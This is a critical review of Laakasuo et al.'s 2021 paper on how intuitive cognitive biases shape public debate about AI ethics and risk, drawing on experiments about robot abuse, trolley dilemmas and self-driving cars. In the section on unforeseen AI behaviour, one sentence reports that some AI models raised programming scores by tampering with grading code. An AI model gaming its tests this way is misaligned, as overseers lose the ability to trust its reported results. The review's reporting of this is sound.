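# Laakasuo et al. (2021) on cognitive biases in public discussion of AI ethics and AI risk

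## The paper and its central argument

People now argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) should drive cars, pick out suspects for the police or keep old people company, and about how dangerous it could become. Few of them have studied computer science or moral philosophy, so they rely on intuition. In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) argue that human intuitions distort the public debate about AI because they took shape long before anything like it existed and fit it badly.

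The article appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Its seven authors, all at the University of Helsinki, came from cognitive science, psychology, computer science and theology. They promise to comment on the conversation itself rather than take part in its disputes, though they also recommend treating robots with respect and regulating technology collectively. They collected no data. The journal labels the article a review, while Finland's national research database lists it as original research in philosophy. The database's label is more accurate, because the authors build an argument and cite findings in support. They do not describe a literature search or a rule for choosing studies, as they would in a systematic review.

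Most of that argument had already appeared in Finnish, in Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki's *Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts the discussion of AI's risks and ethics"), published in the philosophy journal *Ajatus*. The Finnish paper goes through the same cases in the same order. The English version adds four authors and a section on wishful thinking about AI, but contains no mention of the Finnish paper. Because the two overlap so much, they are best counted as one argument.

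### From categories to misjudgement

Laakasuo et al. begin by defining intelligence as "goal-oriented and purposeful action" in surroundings that are at least partly predictable. They define AI in the narrow sense as an algorithm that works purposefully in such surroundings. This definition is broad enough to include a chess program and arguably a thermostat. The authors also assume that AI systems are not conscious, though they acknowledge that scholars disagree about what consciousness is.

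1. People have folk theories, which are intuitive, untaught ways of explaining and predicting some kind of thing. Folk psychology deals with minds, folk biology with living things and folk physics with objects.
2. To apply a folk theory, the mind must first sort what it meets into a category, such as tool, predator, pet or plant. Each category sets off its own inferences, mostly automatically.
3. One of the main dividing lines runs between agents, such as humans and some animals, and everything else. Children draw it very early.
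4. A robot or an AI system falls on both sides of the line. Somebody made it, like a hammer, and it acts towards goals, like an animal.
5. Folk theories formed between about 2 million and 200,000 years ago, when no such thing existed, so evolution supplied no category for it. People go by surface appearance instead, treat the machine as an animal, tool, toy or child, and draw the wrong inferences.
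6. Culture has to supply the missing category, and schools are a place to start.

This account is attractive because it explains opposite mistakes by one cause. People who take AI for a tool will expect it to do only what its programmers foresaw, while people who take it for an agent will credit it with feelings, good judgement or guilt. The article illustrates these errors with cases of a kicked robot, an airline's algorithm and a game-playing program. But unless the account also predicts which category a given machine will trigger, it is hard to refute, because it can explain overestimates and underestimates alike. The authors name two cues, a machine's surface appearance and its goal-directed behaviour, but do not say which prevails when the two point to different categories.

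The argument's weak point is the inference that people misjudge AI because they have no evolved category for it. Humans have no evolved category for money or writing either, yet most adults manage both. Laakasuo and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the brain's face-recognition system can learn to tell birds apart in someone who takes up ornithology, but with a loss of fluency. How large the loss is for AI is an empirical question, and they give no measurement.

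Their definitions also limit how much of folk psychology they can call an error. If AI systems pursue goals, a player who predicts a chess program's moves by asking what it is trying to do has made no mistake. The player goes wrong only by also attributing a self and feelings to the program, and calling even that a mistake assumes the program has neither.

### Agency detection

The authors borrow from the study of religion to explain why people see minds in machines. Agency detection is the mental process of judging whether something is an agent with aims, and according to a well-known hypothesis, it errs towards false alarms. *Religion and Morality* sets out the reasoning. Mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was a worse error for early humans than the reverse, so natural selection should have favoured minds that detect too many agents.

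Suppose, using invented numbers, that overlooking a predator does 100 units of harm and fleeing from nothing does 1. If the chance that a rustle comes from a predator is *p*, ignoring it does 100*p* units of harm on average, and fleeing does 1 − *p*, since the flight is wasted only when there is no predator. Fleeing therefore does less harm whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. At a chance of 2%, someone who ignored a hundred rustles would suffer 200 units of harm on average, while someone who fled every time would suffer 98, even though about 98 of the flights would be unnecessary.

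The arithmetic favours jumpy behaviour, but this does not show that the jumpy animal sees a predator or believes one is there. It could just as well flee when it thinks there is only a 2% chance of one.

Experiments have given the hypothesis little support either. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, find no evidence for an oversensitive detector in almost thirty years. They accept that people, even infants, spot agents quickly. But the classic demonstration, a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers read anger and jealousy into moving geometric shapes, proves less than it seems to, because Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move like agents. People do see faces in clouds, but they correct themselves within about a quarter of a second. When the cues are ambiguous, people seem more inclined to assume that no agent is there. For this, Willard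 and Russell-Wilks cite *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019), which studied threatening situations. Szymanek (2024) is milder and calls the experimental evidence "inconclusive". Some still defend the hypothesis and think its critics have confused the origin of religious belief with what sustains it.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this on 74 people. Each watched 160 short animations of white dots, half showing a walking human figure and half showing the same dots scrambled, under one of four levels of visual noise. An oversensitive detector should make people more inclined to report a figure as noise increases, but the participants became more inclined to report that nobody was there. The researchers also varied expectations by telling one group that 75% of the animations contained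 a walker and the other group that 25% did. The first group was more inclined to report a figure, most clearly at the heaviest noise. Belief in the supernatural did not by itself predict the answers.

A defender of the detector could reply that missing a walker on a screen has no consequences, so the experiment never triggered the bias. The expectation effect is also open to question, because it disappeared among the 26 participants who guessed the purpose of the study early. It may therefore come partly from how people chose to answer, not only from what they saw.

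Over-detection is still a popular explanation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and cites an experiment in which people reported seeing letters or faces in pure noise over a third of the time. But someone had first suggested to them that letters or faces might be there, so the result fits the expectation account at least as well.

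The argument in Laakasuo et al. (2021) would lose less than one might think without the detector. They present it only as a hypothesis and a partial explanation, and their argument rests on the observation that people humanise machines. Willard and Russell-Wilks offer another explanation for this habit, which is that people attribute things to minds when they badly want an explanation and have no simpler one. They developed the idea for gods and weather, and it may not apply to software. If it does, it strengthens the case for education, because a habit that fills gaps in knowledge should be easier to change through teaching than a reflex.

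### A category of its own

Laakasuo and colleagues support their claim that AI breaks the existing categories with the new ontological category hypothesis, which holds that robots and AI fit neither "agent" nor "artifact" and need a category of their own. Their only source for it is a two-page item by Peter Kahn and seven co-authors in the proceedings of a 2011 conference on human-robot interaction, which is too short to do much more than state the hypothesis. The observation that people sometimes treat robots as animals and sometimes as toys fits a simpler account equally well, in which people have only the old categories and switch between them. The new category hypothesis would be better supported than this account if many people gave the same mixed answers about the same robot (for example, that it thinks but cannot die) and kept giving them as they got used to it. Laakasuo and colleagues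 report no such result.

They also use "ontological category" in two senses. A footnote defines ontological categories as implicit predispositions of the human mind, rather than the classifications of any one culture. Yet they argue that the whole difficulty with AI is that the mind has no such predisposition for it. The new category must then be a kind of thing in the world that the mind is not yet predisposed to recognize. Evidence that people already think of robots as a third kind of thing would count against the claim that they are unable to, and vice versa.

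### Conditionals, probability and the public

The paper's boldest claim is that, without extensive education, people "cannot be expected to accurately comprehend AI technologies or ethical problems related to them". Laakasuo et al. argue that people have trouble with conditional statements (if this, then that) and with probability. After a coin lands heads twice in a row, for example, many expect tails, although the flips are independent. Software consists of long chains of conditionals, and machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data, relies on probability.

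Laakasuo and colleagues state the premise with varying strength. In the body of the English article, they write that people "have trouble" with conditionals, but in its conclusion they claim that humans have no innate concept of conditionality. In Finnish, they had written that people cannot grasp conditionals correctly without thorough training.

The evidence supports only the mildest of these. Much of it comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A, often with 4, and miss the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back. People do better when the rule is a social one, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Asked whom to check among a beer drinker, a cola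 drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Psychologists dispute the reason. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby credit an evolved skill at catching cheats. Laakasuo and colleagues cite their work on social exchange to support the claim that algorithms are hard to grasp. Many conditionals in AI ethics are also social rules, such as "If a bank lets software refuse a loan, it must tell the applicant why." Failure with letters and numbers is a poor guide to how people would handle such a rule.

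The move from technology to ethics is even weaker. A voter can judge a rule about medicines without knowing pharmacology, provided someone trustworthy reports how often the drug works and whom it harms. Understanding the algorithm also can't be a requirement for joining the debate, since Laakasuo et al. describe learning systems whose decisions even experts cannot follow in practice.

They have more of a point about probability. Suppose a program checks 10,000 benefit claims, catches all 50 fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 100 honest people along with the 50 cheats, so two in three of the accused are innocent, even though the program sounds accurate. Someone who misses this will misjudge the policy, but a page of arithmetic is enough to explain it, and nobody needs to learn programming to understand it.

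Taken literally, the claim is also hard to reconcile with the authors' aims of democratising AI ethics and governing technology by democratic agreement. If most citizens cannot be expected to understand the ethical problems, then either democratic decisions must wait until they are educated, or the educated must decide in the meantime. The authors argue for neither. They propose widespread education, with more of it in elementary and high schools. It would build a cultural category from features of animals, artifacts and humans, and teach people to regulate their intuitive reactions.

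They propose no curriculum and cite no trial of such teaching, and they give reasons to doubt that it would work. They write that scientific thinking does not fully replace intuition, and that cultural categories do not necessarily work as evolved ones do. For the latter point they cite two of their own book chapters, including *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part one)* by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2021). The Finnish article was franker about the effort required, which it described as years of psychological practice. A modest version of the argument still holds, which is that untaught people probably make some predictable mistakes about AI and teaching might reduce them.

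### Scope and references

Laakasuo and colleagues limit their claim to the general public, as the word "folk" in the title indicates, and write for specialists who address it. They say little about the engineers, officials and risk researchers who make many of the decisions, beyond remarking that scientific training does not remove these biases. Davies and Roy-Stang have since asked how human biases could undermine the effort to align AI with human interests. Laakasuo and colleagues count "around 14" features of human cognition (the Finnish article has about 13), but they never number them or estimate how much each one matters. The features range from the gambler's fallacy, which psychologists have studied for decades, to an "egocentric teleology bias", which the authors describe as new to the literature. This is the tendency to see things as made for our purposes and therefore as good.

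Several of the article's 187 references do not match the sentences that cite them, so its citations should be treated with caution. Reference 156, the only support given for the statement that scientific thinking does not fully replace intuition, is a book on psychedelic drugs in psychiatry. Reference 184, cited for how reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) produces subgoals, is a volume on the history of religions. A remark on anthropomorphism cites a study of autism, and one about activists cites a paper on spitefulness. The authors also cite Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* for people's views of AI as a moral decision-maker, but that paper concerns the behaviour of goal-seeking machines.

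One of these slips involves "Roberts 2002", which the Finnish article cites for the idea that even a hammer carries its designers' values but omits from its bibliography. The English bibliography has, in the place where Roberts would appear alphabetically, a 2002 study of college basketball players whose second author is a Roberts. Presumably somebody searched for the name and year and picked the wrong result.

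Wrong references do not make the claims false. Later in the article, the authors cite proper evidence on scientists' intuitions from experiments by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, in which professional physical scientists fell back on purpose-based explanations. Beside reference 184, they also cite a book that does deal with AI. But the article contains no data of its own, so readers mostly have its citations to check, and some of those don't lead to useful sources.

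## A kicked robot, an airline's algorithm and a game-playing program

The American robotics company Boston Dynamics has published videos of its staff shoving and kicking walking robots to show how well the machines keep their balance. Many viewers feel sorry for the robots and angry with the people, but few feel anything similar for a phone thrown across the room. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude from this contrast that people intuitively treat the robot as a quasi-human agent. They think this is a mistake, because phones, game characters and cute robots "are all equal" in how they process information.

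That overstates the equality, because a robot that senses a shove and moves a leg to stay upright does something a phone can't do. Asking what the robot is trying to do is not a mistake, just as it isn't with a chess program. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that each attributed capacity should be judged separately, since a system's behaviour may justify talk of goals or memory without justifying talk of feelings.

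The viewers' sympathy is misplaced only if AI is not conscious, as Laakasuo et al. assume. They report that Daniel Dennett saw no difference in principle between human and artificial consciousness, while Roger Penrose and Giulio Tononi doubt that ordinary computer chips could support consciousness. The assumption is reasonable for a walking robot.

### How much mind people see

Feeling sorry for a robot is also different from believing that it suffers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three videos of about 35 seconds, chosen at random. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In the others, people kicked a two-legged robot or shoved and taunted a humanoid one. Self-reported anger averaged 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Some who watched the spider video said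 they felt bad for the robot while calling the feeling irrational. These viewers corrected their intuition without special training. The comparison between robots is less certain because the videos also differed in the kind of abuse.

People credit AI with even less feeling when they consider it calmly. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26, and rated each from 0 to 100 on agency (planning and self-control), experience (pain and pleasure), moral agency (being responsible for harm) and moral patiency (being wronged by it).

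| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.85 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 4.86 | Jennie: 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.20 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.41 | Jennie: 35.92 | 95.39 |

Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study attributed far less experience to every AI system than to an ant, and rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock. They saw some planning in these systems but almost no feeling. This fits poorly with Laakasuo and colleagues' claim that people who meet intelligent, goal-directed behaviour usually infer a self and consciousness behind it. But the participants were looking at neutral photographs, and they might well have answered differently after watching a film of a robot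 struggling to its feet.

One of the 14 AI systems was Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Participants thought it more wrong to harm Spot than to harm most of the others, but they didn't think Spot was more capable of experience than most of the others. They thought harming the Tesla car was about as wrong as harming Spot. Presumably few of them thought a car could suffer, so some may have been thinking of damage to expensive property or danger to passengers.

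### Should people be kind to robots?

Laakasuo and colleagues call the sympathy a mistake but still recommend acting on it. They would educate people to approach robots as moral patients, while acknowledging that robots probably aren't, and they expect people to treat robots with respect. Their reason comes from Immanuel Kant's view that cruelty to animals is bad for the person who practises it, whatever the animal feels. Someone who gets used to kicking a thing that seems alive may become more callous towards people.

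Their evidence comes from slaughterhouses. Baran, Rogelberg and Clausen (2016), in *Routinized killing of animals*, analysed data on 10,605 Danish workers in 44 occupations. Slaughterhouse workers had lower physical and psychological well-being than others and more often coped in harmful ways, even after the researchers allowed for the job's low prestige and dirtiness. Slade and Alleyne (2021), in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, report that only 58 of the 10,605 worked in slaughterhouses.

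These findings are only distantly relevant to kicked robots. Baran and colleagues measured the workers' own well-being, not how they treated others. The workers also killed animals that can suffer, often in cold, noisy and dangerous places, so their distress could be a response to the animals' suffering or to the working conditions. Nor does that distress clearly show that they had become callous, since it might equally be a sign that they still felt empathy.

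Slade and Alleyne's review of 14 studies is more relevant. It found no support for a link between slaughterhouse work and violent crime, but did find a link with sexual offences. That link comes from comparing American counties, which can't show whether slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes. A survey of 26 Australian slaughterhouse workers found them more prone to aggression than farmers, but it can't show whether the job caused this.

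Video games would be a closer test of whether abusing lifelike things makes people cruel. Laakasuo and colleagues note that players kill game characters by the thousand and that this seldom upsets anybody. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it makes players cruel, but Laakasuo and colleagues do not discuss that research.

Their advice is also in tension with their plan for schools to teach people to regulate their intuitive reactions to machines. The two aims are compatible, since a person can know that a robot feels nothing and still be gentle with it, but they are hard to combine for the people the authors worry about most. Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with elderly residents, works by arousing affection, and the authors fear that using it may deceive and infantilize people with dementia. Teaching carers and residents to behave as if Paro mattered morally would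 strengthen the impression that it has feelings.

### The moral uncanny valley

Some members of the Helsinki group have tested directly whether a machine's appearance sways moral judgement. They started from the "uncanny valley", the unease many people feel at a robot that looks almost but not quite human. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, gave participants stories in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A picture beside the story showed who was choosing:

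- an ordinary man;
- Asimo, a plainly mechanical robot made by Honda;
- Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*;
- "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face.

Some participants read that the agent made the sacrifice (a "utilitarian" choice), and others read that it refused (a "deontological" one). They rated how moral the decision was from 1 to 7.

First 150 visitors to a public library in Finland, and then 398 people online, rated identical decisions lower when they came from Sonny or iClooney than when they came from the man or Asimo. The effect was small. In the online experiment, the researchers estimated it at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.36). Their formula appears to add the scores of two agents and subtract those of the other two, which would make the average gap about 0.4 points.

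In a University of Helsinki statement about the research, *The appearance of robots affects our perception*, Laakasuo suggested that people may find it hard to decide whether a humanoid is an animal, a human or a tool. That would fit the 2021 article's theory of categories, but the experimenters did not measure confusion. Creepiness alone doesn't explain the result well, because iClooney was creepier than Sonny but did not score significantly lower.

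In a follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), researchers from Helsinki and Turku showed 624 people photographs of whole bodies instead of faces, and the pattern changed. Participants again rated creepy robots lower than the others for sacrificing someone, but higher for refusing to. A further test, which showed 221 people computer-generated faces, found no effect. So appearance can influence how people judge a machine's decision, but the direction depends on the decision and on the pictures. Where a human-like look lowers approval, that counts against the worry that people trust a machine too much because it resembles them.

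### The airline's algorithm

In April 2017 United Airlines wanted four seats on a full flight out of Chicago for its own crew. No passenger would give one up for $800, so software picked who had to leave. One man refused, and security officers dragged him off the plane, leaving him with a concussion. Laakasuo and colleagues present this as "ethical blindness", a failure to notice a moral problem in plain view. They say the staff assumed the software was rational and unbiased and treated its choice as binding, when somebody could simply have offered another passenger a few thousand dollars.

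The article contains no testimony from the staff about what they thought of the software, and its two references for the incident are newspaper reports. Laakasuo et al. concede that further research would have to separate the influence of AI from that of "inflexible corporate hierarchies", although they suspect that AI makes rigid organisations worse.

The hierarchy explains much of this incident. American rules require airlines to set in advance the order in which they refuse boarding on oversold flights, so software of this kind applies company policy. A gate agent with the same list on paper would have had just as much reason to follow it. United published a review later that month that blamed, among other things, the late request for crew seats, an offer that was too low and staff who lacked the freedom to do more. It raised the maximum offer to $10,000. It also promised an automated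 system for finding volunteers, which suggests that it did not see too much faith in software as the problem.

Laakasuo and colleagues also make the broader claim that people tend to find a black-box system (one whose workings nobody can follow) more reliable than a human, because they see algorithms as coolly rational. Yet the researchers acknowledge that people don't consider AI suited to making moral decisions. Later work by the same group shows that this distrust is selective. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), published in *Cognition*, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Three of its ten authors (Laakasuo, Jussi Palomäki and Marianna Drosinou) also worked on the 2021 article.

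Participants approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support than when a human doctor did, whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going or actively ended a patient's life, for example by giving a lethal injection or by removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Participants disapproved more of the AI partly because they believed it was less competent and partly because they felt it could not explain itself well. We would not expect people who see algorithms as perfectly rational to doubt the AI's competence.

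Other experiments also fit neither a general trust in machines nor a general aversion to them. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarizes earlier studies in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a robot's. In the same studies, people accepted it when either kind of nurse disobeyed an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.

These experiments also do not settle what happened at the gate in Chicago. The participants judged a stranger's decision and had nothing to lose. An employee who overrides the system may have to justify that to a manager, and so may follow an algorithm that he or she dislikes. The United case cannot show that the software itself produced the deference, because there was no comparison group. An experimenter would have to give some staff an instruction from a computer and others the same instruction from a supervisor,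 and see who objects.

### Responsibility without consciousness

Treating software as an authority risks letting the people behind it escape blame. Laakasuo and colleagues think AI systems can hardly bear moral or legal responsibility in the near future. They describe moral agency as a spectrum and allow that a system without consciousness might have some degree of it if it behaved enough like a human, but they note that most philosophers would put AI near the bottom. A system can affect people's welfare without being responsible for anything, and then we have to ask whether the people who designed it or chose to use it are responsible.

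The public seems to place some systems higher. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, the Tesla car scored 54.58 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee but well below a corporation. The researchers warn that seeing machines as moral agents could draw responsibility away from developers. Their measure may exaggerate the problem, because it averages ratings of how far the thing deserves to be held responsible and how wrong it would be for it to harm a person. Someone could rate the second highly simply because cars kill people.

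### "They only do what they have been programmed to do"

The opposite error, according to Laakasuo and colleagues, is to treat AI as an ordinary tool and conclude that it can do only what its programmers intended. Their main counterexample is a program that DeepMind trained on several Atari video games in 2013, which beat the best human players at some of them. The program received the screen's pixels and the score and could make the same moves as a human player, but nobody told it what a ball or an enemy was.

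The program learned by reinforcement learning. For each situation *s* and possible move *a*, it estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total score it could expect from there on, with later points counting for a little less. After a move, it nudged the old estimate towards a better-informed one:

points just scored + *γ* × (best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *γ* is the discount on later points, a number just below 1. Suppose, in an invented example, that *γ* is 0.9. Moving right scores 1 point and leads to a situation worth 2, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Moving left scores nothing but leads to a situation worth 10, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The program will learn to move left, although no programmer wrote that rule. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a later version learned to dig a tunnel at the side, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall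 and cleared it from above.

The familiar sentence is therefore true, because people wrote the learning rule and chose the score. It misleads if the listener infers that those people knew what the program would end up doing, which depended on the game as well as the code. Laakasuo and colleagues say that such systems create their own subgoals, but this describes the program only loosely. It stored estimates of future score and no goals, even though digging the tunnel looks like a subgoal.

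Newer systems can also surprise their makers in unwelcome ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some of the latest models had raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the grading code.

Laakasuo et al. give good examples of unforeseen behaviour but cite no survey showing how many people draw the wrong inference. Some people who use the sentence probably mean that a machine has no will of its own and that its makers must answer for it. That view is close to the authors' own, and it can be true however unexpectedly the machine behaves.

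Some of their examples don't concern learning, either. They describe adversarial attacks, in which someone adds noise to a photograph, too faint for people to see, and an image-recognition program then labels a dog an ostrich. They offer this as a case of small changes in the environment leading a system to learn something different, but the program has usually finished learning by then, and the noise exposes an existing weakness. They also mention at least three sudden stock-market falls involving trading algorithms. One, in 2013, began when hackers posted false news from the Associated Press's Twitter account.

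Laakasuo et al. sensibly conclude that institutions and the law should pay attention to testing algorithms in varied environments. For trading programs, that would include testing them against one another as well as against people. Firms keep these programs secret, so a regulator would probably have to arrange the tests.

The authors admit that testing guarantees nothing once something new enters the environment. Even in a familiar environment, testing can easily miss rare faults. If a system misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that 1,000 independent trials will all go well. Testers can reduce that chance by running more trials, but only for the kinds of situation they think to include.

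### Human-like advisers and perceived risk

If anthropomorphism distorts the debate about AI risk, it should change how risky people think AI is. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested for this effect with 1,256 people who received investment advice from a chatbot. The researchers varied the chatbot's name ("David" or a bot number), picture (a man or a computer) and style (chatty or mechanical). Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

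Each extra point of human-likeness that people saw in the chatbot was associated with 0.218 points more "cognitive trust", or belief in its competence, and each point of trust with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Through trust, then, each point of human-likeness corresponded to about 0.07 points less perceived risk (0.218 × −0.320). But among people with equal trust, each point of human-likeness was associated with 0.154 points more perceived risk. The two add up to about +0.084, so people who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk overall.

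Human-likeness also may not have caused any of this. The researchers randomly assigned only the name, picture and style, and these made no significant difference to trust. People who are inclined to trust chatbots may also be inclined to see them as more human.

Human-likeness lowered perceived risk through trust more strongly among people who knew little about investing (−0.093) than among those who knew a lot (−0.060). With trust held equal, human-likeness was clearly associated with higher perceived risk only among the more knowledgeable. This gives some support to Laakasuo and colleagues' faith in education. However, Reani and colleagues let participants rate their own knowledge, so they may have measured confidence. They also asked about financial markets and investments, whereas the 2021 article proposes teaching people how AI works.

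## Self-driving cars and police profiling

Laakasuo and colleagues turn from wrong categories to shortcuts in moral thinking, because someone could understand exactly what a self-driving car is and still reason badly about whether to allow it on the road. They call the first shortcut folk consequentialism: judging a technology only by a rough count of benefits and harms, without regard to rights or duties. The name comes from consequentialism, the theory that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.

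Laakasuo et al. give the example of the argument that self-driving cars will eventually save lives, so companies should be allowed to test them on public roads and risk a few deaths. They object that the people on those roads never agreed to take part, and compare them to crash test dummies. They add that no university ethics board would approve such an experiment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers kill 10 people per billion kilometres and test cars kill 20. A billion kilometres of testing then causes 10 extra deaths. If the testing leads to a car that kills only 5 people per billion kilometres, that car will save 500 lives over the next 100 billion kilometres. Even a 2% chance of success would make up for the deaths in testing. But the company has a motive to exaggerate that chance, and its engineers might learn as much on a closed track. A careful consequentialist would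 ask about both, so rough counting is a fault by consequentialist standards too. The lack of consent is a separate objection that would remain even if all the numbers were right.

That objection needs limits, because pedestrians don't individually agree to share the road with learner drivers or new models of lorry either. If they accept those risks at all, they do so through laws their representatives could have refused to pass.

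Laakasuo and colleagues also give little evidence that ordinary people reason in this way. They cite three academic works on the ethics of self-driving cars to support their claim that consequentialist arguments are prominent in debates about new technology. One of their examples isn't consequentialist. They imagine a car that protects its passenger rather than a pedestrian, because nobody would buy it otherwise, and blame this on "vulgar consequentialism". But someone who counted every life equally would have no reason to favour the passenger.

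### Which car would people buy?

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put such choices to Americans in six online surveys between June and November 2015. Each survey had 182 to 451 participants, who each earned 25 cents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second varied the number of pedestrians, and approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save just one.

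Participants were less willing to ride in such a car themselves. In the third survey, they rated out of 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. In the sixth survey, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths.

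Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people endorse consequentialism until they have to make the sacrifice themselves. The figures fit that conclusion, but some participants were imagining a relative or their own child in the car, and many people think they have special duties to their children, so selfishness isn't the only possible motive.

The fifth survey is harder to reconcile with the charge of folk consequentialism. Participants rated the sacrifice as moral but tended to oppose a law enforcing it. Even when an algorithm would save ten people, average agreement with such a law was below the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 33 to 46 out of 100). Self-interest may explain some of this opposition too, but people who judged only by the number of deaths would presumably have wanted the law.

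Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their participants may not have represented the American public and that opinion on such a new issue could change. They also point out that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars might cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from buying a safer technology, which is itself a reasonable argument from consequences.

### Killing by hand and killing by button

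According to Laakasuo et al., another bias makes deaths caused by self-driving cars seem less serious than they are. They write that people find killing one person to save another more acceptable when it is done by pressing a button or pulling a guillotine's rope than by strangling. They call this the doctrine of double effect, but that doctrine distinguishes harm intended as a means from harm only foreseen as a side effect. A pilot who bombs civilians to terrify their government uses their deaths as a means, while one who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some neighbours will die, causes their deaths as a side effect, even though both pilots kill by pressing a button.

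In the Finnish version, Laakasuo and colleagues call the bias *välinesokeus* ("instrument blindness"), a name that fits their description better. Both versions cite the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff as calling the phenomenon a bias, but in the sentence they quote, he accuses the doctrine's defenders of using a biased method.

Psychologists have studied the effect that Laakasuo et al. describe, calling it "personal force". Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, define this as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and acts directly on the victim. They asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless somebody drops a sixth man off a footbridge into its path. In one version the agent pushes him by hand, and in another with a pole. In two others the agent uses a switch to open a trapdoor, standing either beside the man or at a distance.

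Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference. Participants' judgments depended on whether the agent's own muscles moved the victim. They thought it less acceptable to push the man with a pole than to drop him with a nearby switch. A pole is also an instrument, so even the term "instrument blindness" is not quite accurate.

Greene and colleagues then looked at how personal force interacts with intention. They reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, in which a higher number means that people found the action more permissible:

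| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the ratings only when the agent used the victim as a means. A new experiment with 366 people showed the same pattern. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) used 46 dilemmas and also found that judgements depended on both factors.

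The pattern also appears outside the United States. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three trolley dilemmas for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in every country ranked the three dilemmas in the same order of acceptability, though people in Eastern countries accepted the sacrifice less than those in Western ones. A team led by Bence Bago and Balazs Aczel later repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. They found an effect of personal force in every cultural region, but clear evidence only in the West that this effect depends on intention.

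There is good evidence that people judge killing by hand more harshly, but that evidence does not apply easily to cars. A pedestrian's death in a crash is normally a side effect, and personal force made little difference to how people judged side effects. A human driver who runs someone over also kills with a machine, so the use of a machine can't explain why a self-driving car would seem less culpable. In their fifth survey, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people rated a life-saving sacrifice about equally moral whether a driver or an algorithm made it.

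Laakasuo and colleagues also need a reason to call it a mistake to judge strangling someone more harshly than killing them by pressing a button. They point out that somebody dies either way, but this makes the difference in judgement a mistake only if consequences alone matter, which is the view they are criticising. Even if it is a mistake, people could be judging the strangler too harshly rather than the button-presser too leniently.

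### Who answers for a crash?

A court can usually decide whether a human driver who killed someone was at fault, but when a self-driving car kills someone, responsibility may be spread across programmers, managers and manufacturers so that nobody is clearly to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Laakasuo and colleagues expect that senior managers will escape blame, the company will pay a fine at most, and the victim's family will feel that nobody has answered for the death.

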